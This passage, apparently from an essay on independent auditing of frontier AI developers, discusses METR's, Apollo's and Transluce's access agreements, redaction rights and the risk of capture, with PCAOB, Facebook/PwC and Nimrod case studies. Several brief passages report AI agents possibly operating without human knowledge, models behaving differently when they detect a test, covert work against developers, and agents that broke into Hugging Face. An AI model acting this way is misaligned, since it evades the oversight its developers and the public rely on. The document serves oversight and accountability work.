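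Some people also doubt that the improvement is real. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, explains his suspicions in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Based on earlier trends, he would have expected a Big Four rate of 14% to 17%. He notes that the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and that audit firms can challenge draft findings in private. He admits that he is speculating, because the law keeps the process secret. Ernst & Young, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

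Two other facts lend some support to Kramer's worry, though neither proves it. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's financial penalties fell by half in 2025, to around $17.6 million. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes an international survey of audit regulators that has recorded a rise since 2022 in the number of inspected audits with at least one problem. Inspecting the auditors clearly helps the public, which would otherwise have no deficiency rate to debate, but the inspector also depends on whoever appoints its board and sets its budget.

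### METR's pilot and dependence without payment

An assessor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR is funded by its supporters, not by fees from the companies it assesses, though it says AI companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units companies use to meter model use. Its more serious dependence is on companies' willingness to give it access.

In the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published one report on all four, with the companies deciding which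 non-public information it could disclose. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small operations of this kind but could not have made them very hard to stop.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR rightly calls this an improvement, since it had to submit reports for approval under some earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments. But the companies kept a good deal of power in other ways.

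Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot silently and for any reason. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it and then leave. Four companies finished, and readers cannot know whether any others started. If an audit of the promise about staff objections began with five developers on the same terms, and the two that had ignored their engineers dropped out, the published report would cover only the three with good records. Readers would get the wrong idea of the industry even if everything in the report were true.

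Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. Some details that supported its main claims were therefore removed without a specific notice.

METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. Careful writers drop claims they can't defend, but METR mentions these omissions while explaining how its need for good relationships with companies affected its work, and it doesn't say whether flattering claims had to meet the same standard. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although an employee choosing where to work or a regulator deciding which company to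 examine would want them.

METR states that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and it stands by its conclusions. It deserves credit for disclosing this, and the four competitors might well have refused to take part on stricter terms. Outsiders probably learned more from the pilot than they would have without it. But a conduct audit on these terms could not support a claim that a developer keeps its promises, because developers who break their promises have the most reason to use the exit.

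Repeated audits could make the auditor more dependent on the company. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argues that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessments of a single model at its release. This seems right for conduct too, since a promise about staff objections applies to every release. But an assessor who hopes to return each year has to stay on good terms with the company, unless someone else chooses the assessor.

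### Remedies and what they cost

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations written mainly for the US government, proposes that someone other than the developer should choose the evaluator, at least in some cases. It warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. Under the proposal, government agencies could rate evaluators on set criteria, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. This resembles the Gujarat design, though notably it was a developer that proposed it.

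The proposal is tentative, though. Its basic requirement is that developers engage at least one qualified evaluator, which leaves the choice with them, and agencies "could" add random assignment. The proposal also covers catastrophic risks rather than ethical commitments in general, although evaluators would be free to publish concerns about how a developer behaved during the review.

Assigning auditors has drawbacks even when it works. A developer may get an auditor who knows a lot about biological weapons but little about the cybersecurity question its engineers were arguing over. Each new auditor needs weeks to learn the company's systems and is another outsider who could leak its secrets. A draw is also easier to predict when few organisations are available. If five qualify, but two have staff who recently left the developer and another is busy, the developer can guess which of the remaining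 two will be chosen.

*Pooled funding* would keep an auditor's income from depending on any one client. Anthropic suggests government money or a common industry fund. The cost is probably manageable. AstraZeneca's ethics audit took around 2,000 person-hours. If a conduct audit of a frontier developer took ten times as long, at an assumed $400 an hour, it would cost $8 million, and yearly audits of twelve developers would cost $96 million. Somebody would still have to set the fees and collect the money. Developers who disliked the findings could press for a smaller budget or refuse to contribute, so the fund would probably need a legal levy. Pooled funding also would not have solved METR's problem in the pilot, where the companies controlled METR's access rather than its income.

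*Accreditation* would set a minimum standard. Anthropic wants governments to explore licences for evaluators, who would have to certify their independence and might have to disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment. It also mentions cooling-off periods after someone leaves a job. These rules would exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but certification is not enough on its own, since the auditors in Gujarat were certified too. Licensing is much more useful if someone inspects the work afterwards, as the PCAOB does. Strict rules would also reduce the number of auditors, at least at first. They would shut out new organisations that cannot afford the paperwork, and cooling-off periods would exclude many of the people who know best how developers make decisions because they used to work at one.

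With *public appointment*, a government agency would choose the auditor or do the audit itself. Anthropic thinks a government evaluator could eventually supplement or even replace independent ones. If the law gave the agency a right of entry, a developer could not revoke its access. But the agency would have to compete with developers for staff, and a new administration could replace its leaders, as happened at the PCAOB. Also, if officials judged how well a company kept its voluntary ethical commitments, a cautious company might respond by promising less.

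All four remedies require more qualified people than seem to be available. Anthropic acknowledges that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The twelve yearly audits in the example above would take 240,000 hours, the work of about 130 people employed full time. Some of them would need to understand AI training well enough to tell whether a reply to a safety objection answers it or only sounds convincing, and none of them should be hoping for a job at the company. Mixed teams would help, because accountants and investigators could do most of the work, which is tracing dates, messages and approvals, and leave a few safety researchers to grade the replies.

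A developer could arrange a credible audit without waiting for a law. It could pay three years' fees in advance into an account it cannot draw on, and ask an outside body to choose the auditor. It could also agree that, if it withdraws, the auditor may announce the withdrawal and say what stage the audit had reached.

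## Getting access to internal decisions

Even an auditor whom the developer neither chose nor pays can fail for lack of evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and public products. When a developer shares more, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees.

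Assessors who test a model before its release learn mostly about the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside researchers often share a single, capped connection to a model with other testers, and hit the cap before they can test it thoroughly. A developer could fix that by raising the cap, but even an auditor with unlimited use of the model would need access to the company to find out whether a manager read an engineer's results before the launch.

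### Five depths of access

Take the engineer who reported that a new model behaves differently when it detects a test, and whose manager closed the ticket without opening the results. How much an auditor learns about this case depends on how much internal access they have.

The auditor can learn from public statements what the company promised and when it released the model, but not whether it kept the promise.

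With *requested documents*, the auditor can read the ticket, the one-line reply and the papers that the executives signed. This is enough to see that the reply ignored the engineer's point. But the company interprets the request and does the searching. If the auditor asks for "all safety objections to this model" and the company looks only at objections submitted through its official form, the auditor won't see warnings sent by e-mail, like those at OpenAI.

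With access to *system logs and message channels*, the auditor can search the records directly. The logs show that nobody opened the attachment, and the messages may show why, if the manager told a colleague, "Closing this one so we don't slip." This is probably the largest gain in access, because the auditor can find things that the company forgot about or hoped nobody would ask for. However, staff also use message channels to discuss their health and pay, and if they know that an auditor is reading, some will make their franker remarks by phone instead.

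An auditor who attends meetings can notice things that rarely get into the minutes, such as executives spending far less time on an objection than on the launch video. But people behave better in front of an auditor, and they may have settled the matter before the meeting.

Staff can describe objections that nobody wrote down and tell the auditor which records to look for. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR. But staff can also misremember or hold a grudge, and interviewing them well takes skill.

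An auditor needs several of these kinds of access at once. One who can talk to staff but not search the logs will be unable to confirm much of what they hear, and one who has only the logs may not know which of ten million messages to read.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale that shows readers how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves.

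| Level | What it adds | How much confidence it gives | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | An outside assessment that leans heavily on what the company provides | Lowest, and mainly about one system's properties | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at risks across the company | Higher, and about the company as well as its systems | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
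| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Higher again | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough verification to catch a company that sets out to deceive | Highest: auditors can rule out deception that matters to the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

The IAASB's two levels of assurance mostly reflect how much work the auditor did. This scale puts more weight on how far the auditor had to trust the company, which is useful when an audit is checking whether the company keeps its word. The scale is a proposal rather than an established standard, and its contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all do this kind of assessment.

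An audit of conduct needs at least AAL-2, because an AAL-1 assessment would barely cover facts about the company rather than the model, such as whether managers answer objections. Nobody can yet reach AAL-4, so any opinion that a company kept its promise implicitly assumes that the company did not deceive the auditor. At any level, a single message in which a manager admits to closing tickets unread can be enough to support an unfavourable opinion.

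Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to governance records and staff interviews as well as to models, and they suggest ways to protect secrets. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive files on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The AI system could work well for message channels, because it could pick out messages about safety objections and leave out employees' medical news. But if the company writes the system's instructions, the auditor still depends on the company to decide what to share, as with document requests.

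### What Anthropic offered METR

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slowing the growth of AI capabilities. He proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. This pledge is unusually relevant to conduct because it covers commitments, while most outside evaluators only look at models.

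Anthropic followed up on October 15 with *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that the company had started to give this access to a team from METR. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would therefore see the information and share their conclusions.

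The main terms are as follows:

- *People and tools.* Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).
- *Staff.* Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, as Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA.
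- *Publication.* METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- *Redaction.* Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories. Syzov lists customer data, communications protected by legal privilege and details of model architecture as examples.
- *Comment on redactions.* METR may say in public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

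Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

On paper, these are good terms for an auditor of conduct. An engineer whose objection went nowhere could walk over to a METR employee's desk and say so. The weak point is the redaction right. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic itself decides what falls into the redactable categories, so their breadth depends on Anthropic's interpretation. Redacting architecture details would rarely matter in a dispute about a staff objection, but redacting legally privileged material could matter a great deal, because a manager can copy a lawyer into almost any e-mail. The right was also broader for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), when Anthropic could redact any non-public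 information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits practical details such as desks and laptops better than it fits the evaluators' authority, because bank examiners are there by law and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic may be trying to narrow this gap. According to EconoTimes, it aims to have a proposal ready by December 15 on how governments could fund evaluators, get them access and keep them independent.

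### What OpenAI offered its four assessors

Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on the same day as Amodei. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. The list quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with the staff responsible and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

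| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of changes to training, flagged behaviour, and researchers who can explain them |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as OpenAI trains them | Model internals |
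| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Relevant checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and has preliminarily agreed to also assess OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Apollo's four-month pilot, which involves six people, is the longest of those with a published length.

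Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work on site for six weeks from early December. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce, and it must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This is a clever term because readers could draw their own conclusions from a refusal, such as a company declining to show an auditor all the messages about an objection.

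OpenAI controls more of what Transluce may publish. It can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may say so if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over OpenAI and also hears disputes about access and redaction. The public has to trust the committee to act on the findings.

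All four assessments, as OpenAI and the assessors describe them, cover models, tests and monitoring. They may well make OpenAI's models safer, but none of them examines whether its executives listen to staff who object, and if they didn't, an assessor would find out only by accident.

### When an employee tells Apollo something

An assessor working in a developer's offices will hear internal information. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts whom Apollo may talk to and what it may publish afterwards.

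OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees who can speak to assessors. NPR reports that if someone who is not on the list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before the two have a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but not an engineer whom managers have ignored and who wants to speak without their knowledge.

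The second restriction, according to Apollo's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, is that Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose that an approved employee tells Apollo, "My manager closed my ticket without opening the results." There are three ways this could go:

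1. OpenAI attests that the statement is true, and Apollo publishes it.
2. OpenAI declines, but Apollo finds a server log which shows that nobody opened the file. Apollo can publish what the log shows, unless OpenAI redacts it as confidential.
3. OpenAI declines and there is no log. Apollo can publish that OpenAI would not attest to something, and that its conclusions are weaker as a result.

The rule is defensible because employees get things wrong, and a careless remark at lunch shouldn't end up in a public report as a fact. Financial auditors also look for other evidence before relying on what someone told them. The right to disclose a refusal is valuable too, since without it readers would not know that anything was missing.

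For an audit of conduct, though, the rule is seriously flawed. It works best for facts that left a record, which an auditor could often have found anyway, and worst for facts only a witness can supply, such as a manager's warning in a corridor to "let this one go". The company also decides whether to confirm evidence against itself. And if only three people were in the corridor, OpenAI can more or less work out who talked from the request for an attestation.

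A right of reply would protect the company almost as well. The auditor would send the company the claim, without the witness's name, and allow ten days for a correction or denial. The auditor would then decide whether the evidence was strong enough to publish the claim, and would print any denial next to it. Brundage and colleagues recommend something close to this, giving companies structured chances to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions.

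### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Altman pledged in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal company systems. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors have a very narrow scope, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read internal Slack messages. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

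OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. Transluce's agreement gives some support to the idea that this is a first phase, because both sides intend to follow up with broader and deeper access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

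Mowshowitz's view seems about right. He is glad that OpenAI has voluntarily let in credible assessors to do useful work, but he thinks the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no Slack account would struggle to do their job. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

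The episode is also a small example of a conduct audit, because anyone can compare the public promise with the part of the terms that is public. The comparison was this easy only because the assessors had negotiated the right to describe the restrictions placed on them.

### The dispute over embedding

Apollo gives the fullest case for putting assessors inside companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, which Apollo argues is too late and too narrow. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and Apollo thinks final tests could not have caught the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. The danger from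 a model often depends heavily on the company's norms and safeguards, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff react to worrying behaviour.

The last of these arguments matters most for conduct. Nobody can observe a company's norms through a connection to its model. An assessor who spends months in the building can see what usually happens when somebody objects, not only what is recorded in the files the company picked out.

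In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access "to people, primarily". He argues that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than an auditor with none. He is exaggerating, since an auditor can search a million documents in an afternoon, and AI tools keep making this easier. But a search finds only what the auditor thought to look for, and the quickest way to learn that a team calls its safety objections "launch nits" is to ask someone on the team.

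Yet Chiodo also criticises embedding. Auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to criticise people who have nearly become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Gyges makes a harsher version of this argument about METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

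The points about staffing and revocable authority are hard to answer. If a conduct audit took ten times as long as AstraZeneca's, it would occupy about eleven people for a year. METR has six people at Anthropic, and they also have to assess the risks from its models. But Gyges's conclusion goes too far. Anthropic could end METR's access, but its investors, its staff and the press would see it do so. That gives METR some leverage, which it would not have over a company that had never let it in.

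The warning about capture is harder to weigh because these programmes are only weeks or months old, and nobody can know yet how their assessors will behave after two years of socialising with staff. It seems plausible enough to plan for. The best answer is probably to divide the work between two teams. One would sit inside the company, talk to staff and collect evidence. The other, which had never worked inside the company, would read the evidence and decide whether each objection got a proper answer. Capture could still affect what the inside team chose to collect, so its members should rotate, and staff should be able to reach the outside team directly. This arrangement would cost more and be slower, and the outside team would sometimes misunderstand evidence that was clear to people who had been present.

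Chiodo and Edwards also worry about redaction. Amodei reserved the right to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but ruled out removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that a company which reserves such a right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This is too strong, since an auditor who published the details of an unfixed security flaw would make people less safe. Edwards has the better argument. She expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and a ban on removing unfavourable findings doesn't prevent that. An embarrassing message about a launch date is both unfavourable and proprietary, so the company can honestly say it removed the message because it is proprietary. Someone outside the company, such as a retired judge whom both sides accept,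 should therefore decide disputed redactions.

### What stays hidden

Even an auditor with building access, a Slack account and permission to talk to anyone would miss some of what goes into a decision. A contract can narrow some of these gaps.

- *Deleted messages.* This is the easiest gap to narrow. The contract can suspend automatic deletion, require staff to discuss releases only on company systems, and give the auditor a log of what people delete. It can't bring back messages that were gone before anyone signed it, or reach a group chat on private phones.
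- *Unrecorded conversations.* The contract can require executives to decide on releases in a minuted meeting, and to write up within a day anything they settled elsewhere. An honest company would then leave a much better record. A dishonest one would leave a neat record of a decision that it had already made over lunch, although somebody at the lunch might tell the auditor.
- *Legally privileged advice.* Companies have a real reason to withhold this, because in many courts a company that shows legal advice to an outsider can lose the right to keep it out of a lawsuit. The contract can still require a list of every withheld document, with its date, authors and general subject, and let an independent lawyer check that each one really contains legal advice. The auditor would then at least know that eleven withheld e-mails date from the night before the release.
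- *Options that nobody raised.* If no one suggested delaying the launch, there is no message to find. The contract can require each release paper to set out the case for waiting. This helps a little, but people who have already made up their minds can write a feeble case for waiting in five minutes.
- *Motives.* A manager who closes a ticket may be lazy, may be afraid of missing a deadline, or may sincerely believe that the engineer is wrong. No clause can give an auditor access to the reason. The auditor can compare what the manager wrote at the time with what he did in similar cases, and should report the result as an inference.

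Most of these clauses work only from the day the company signs them. If a developer wants an audit of next year's releases, it should stop deleting messages and start keeping proper minutes now, even if it has not yet found an auditor.

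## Checking the documents, and how this step misleads

Most audits start with files, which are easy to collect and help an auditor decide whom to question later. Suppose the developer that promised to answer staff objections now requires a manager to sign a form before each release, stating that every safety objection to the model has an answer. The auditor has to find out whether this requirement ever stops a release.

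### From one case to a sample

Auditors usually begin with a walkthrough, in which they follow a single case from start to finish. Here the auditor would trace one engineer's objection through to the signed form, finding out who received it and who wrote the reply. What people do often differs from the written procedures, and a walkthrough is a quick way to notice this. The auditor might learn, for instance, that the manager fills in the form from memory.

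The auditor next tests the control's design by asking whether it would work if everyone followed it perfectly. This one would not work if the form covered only objections in the official ticket system, because an e-mailed warning would never appear on it. It would also be weak if the manager who signs the form is the one whose launch an open objection would delay. If the design is bad, there is little point in checking how faithfully people follow it.

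If the design is sound, the auditor tests operating effectiveness over a period, using four methods.

| Method | What the auditor does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks managers how they check for open objections | Managers may recite the procedure instead of describing what they do |
| Observation | Watches a manager complete the form | The manager may take more care than usual |
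| Inspection | Reads the forms, tickets and replies from past releases | A signature looks the same whether or not the signer checked anything |
| Reperformance | Rebuilds the list of open objections on a past release day and compares it with the form | Objections that nobody recorded are still missing |

Inquiry is the weakest method. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) quotes a security writer's example in which one assessor checks that a company has a strong password policy, while another tries to set up an account with a weak password. The auditor of the promise could similarly file a test objection, with the board's permission, and see whether a manager can still sign the form.

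The starting point of a test also affects what an auditor can find. An auditor who starts from the ticket log can find logged objections that nobody answered, but has to start from e-mails and code review comments to find warnings that were never logged.

Sampling can also miss a lot. If staff raised forty objections last year and managers suppressed one, a random sample of ten has only a one in four chance of including it. Financial auditors sample because a company may have a million invoices, but an auditor with only forty objections to check should read them all.

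### What a certificate attests

A company might offer a certificate as evidence that its procedures work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its work on AI. The organisation decides which activities the system covers, assesses their risks and selects controls. An outside certification body then checks that the system meets the standard and rechecks it periodically.

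The certificate is evidence that the company has made people responsible for AI risk, audits itself and has managers review the results. It doesn't show that a model is safe, that a release decision was right, or that managers listened to an engineer. It helps to check the scope first, because a certificate that covers only a customer service product provides no evidence about the company's research lab.

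Gray quotes another security expert on ISO 27001, a similar standard for information security. The expert compares a certified company to an athlete who designs a high-jump bar, writes down its height, and jumps over it while the certifier watches. This is a little unfair, since the standard sets some requirements for everyone. But he is right that readers need to see the company's risk assessment and chosen controls to judge how demanding its certification was.

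### PwC and Facebook

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The resulting order required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional assess that programme every two years. Facebook hired PwC, one of the Big Four accounting firms.

In 2014 an app on Facebook gathered data on millions of users, and its developer sold the data to the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. CBS News reports that Facebook executives found out in December 2015, so they knew for more than a year of the period covered by PwC's assessment of Facebook's privacy controls, February 2015 to February 2017. PwC concluded that the controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices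 found no problems* (2018), the public version of the assessment does not make clear whether Facebook had told PwC about the sale.

The best public evidence of PwC's methods is its first assessment, which Facebook (2013) sent to the FTC. It covers the 180 days to February 11, 2013. Thirteen PwC staff spent 15 weeks on site and held more than 65 meetings. They tested the controls by inquiry, observation and inspection, so PwC did not simply accept Facebook's word that the controls existed. Gray warns that an auditor's "inquiry test" can mean asking employees rote questions that repeat management's claims. Outsiders cannot tell how much of PwC's work was like that, because the public version hides the contents of the tables that describe the tests, which fill more than 50 of the 79 pages.

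Facebook itself wrote the nine "assertions" that PwC used as criteria, and by 2015 it had 61 controls (Facebook, 2015) to support them. One assertion was that it gave personal information to outside developers only for stated purposes and with users' "implicit or explicit consent". PwC gave an opinion on whether the controls worked by these criteria, but disclaimed responsibility for Facebook's compliance with privacy laws. Gray adds that the assessors of Google and Facebook do not appear to have listed the privacy promises that the companies made outside their official policies. Compiling such a list would be one of the first steps in a conduct audit.

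The criteria also left room for a change users would probably have cared about. The FTC (2019) alleges that, about four months after the order became final in August 2012, Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy settings page telling users that apps their friends used could receive their data. Facebook kept sharing the data. PwC gave a favourable opinion for its first assessment period, which included this change. If consent can be "implicit", a company can argue that users who never saw a warning have still agreed.

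Facebook's controls on developers show the same weakness. In the first assessment, Facebook gives two examples of how it detected misuse: user complaints, and apps without a working link to a privacy policy. A developer who quietly sold data would probably not be caught either way, because users would not know about the sale and the link would work. Facebook generally did not vet developers before giving them data, according to a complaint by the Department of Justice (2019). Developers "simply had to check a box" agreeing to its terms. An auditor could confirm that every developer had ticked the box without learning what any of them did with the data.

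Gray describes assessments of this type as potentially circular, because management asserts that its programme is reasonable and the assessor relies on that assertion to certify it. That goes slightly too far for PwC, which found a real problem in 2013. Facebook was sharing user data with phone makers, and PwC tested its partnerships with Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry. PwC found only "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether the partners followed its data policy, according to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018).

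Facebook's response was more damning than the original lapse. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, Facebook replaced the control with one that no longer required manufacturers to validate their compliance, only to agree to the data policy. PwC tested the new control in the next two assessments and listed no exceptions, even though it gave Facebook no better idea of what the phone makers were doing with the data.

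The FTC had some warning that the assessments were narrow. E-mails obtained by the privacy group EPIC (2018) show that FTC staff questioned whether the 2015 assessment covered the effect of companies that Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its explanation to Facebook, which it called "our client". PwC confirmed that the assessment excluded independently run affiliates, though it had tested Facebook's controls where those affiliates used them.

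The FTC tightened the rules in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty. The assessor now has to gather and test facts independently, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. In its 230-page first report under these rules, the consulting firm Protiviti found "gaps and weaknesses" and substantial work still to do, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. This is encouraging, but it isn't a clean comparison, because Protiviti examined a new and more demanding programme in its first six months and so had more to find fault with.

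### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributed the fire to fuel that leaked onto hot pipes, in a part of the fuselage the crew could not reach.

The Nimrod had a safety case, a written argument that it was safe enough to fly. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that it missed the key dangers. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the main criticisms. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipes, was both "Open" and "Unclassified". At handover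 meetings in 2004, BAE Systems nevertheless gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the job properly.

Readers would not have learned about Cambridge Analytica from PwC's published opinions, but anyone who counted the open entries in the Nimrod's hazard list could have seen that the work was unfinished. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, which draws on the review, reports that the ministry accepted the work with little challenge. Haddon-Cave thought it unfortunate that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ had asked "some intelligent questions". They could have asked, for example, why nobody had classified a fire hazard before QinetiQ signed off.

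Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes a passage according to which people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. On that assumption, the safety case was just paperwork to complete. Haddon-Cave nevertheless believed that a proper safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. AI developers who are starting to write safety cases can learn from both points.

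### Why good paperwork can hide bad practice

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect them to. When the structures would get in the way of daily work, organisations keep them separate from that work, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. A company can do this without planning a fraud, by sincerely writing a policy and then letting busy people work around it.

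Facebook's policy on developers was decoupled in this sense. On paper, one rule applied to everybody. But in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019), an FTC commissioner who thought the 2019 settlement too lenient says internal documents showed that Facebook would let apps collect excessive user information if they spent more than a certain amount on advertising, and would cut off apps that spent less. Similarly, the formal process for the Nimrod was a hazard analysis, but people's real confidence came from the aircraft's long record.

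In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that audits can become rituals that give people comfort whether or not anyone has shown that they work. In his account, auditors come to check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and organisations reshape themselves to be easy to audit. Facebook's new control on phone makers fits this account well, because a signed agreement is easier to audit than a manufacturer's behaviour, and the assessor, the company and the regulator could all put a clean result on file. Similarly, people at the Nimrod handover meetings could treat agreement that the task was complete as a substitute for completing it.

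*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), by the safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander, offers the most practical of the three ideas. It describes safety work that makes people more confident without justification, because the work could not have revealed a problem. Checking whether phone makers had accepted a policy could not reveal that one of them was breaking it. Much of the Nimrod safety case had the same flaw for a different reason. Hazard analysis can reveal dangers, but people who already believed the aircraft was safe did not do it well enough to find any.

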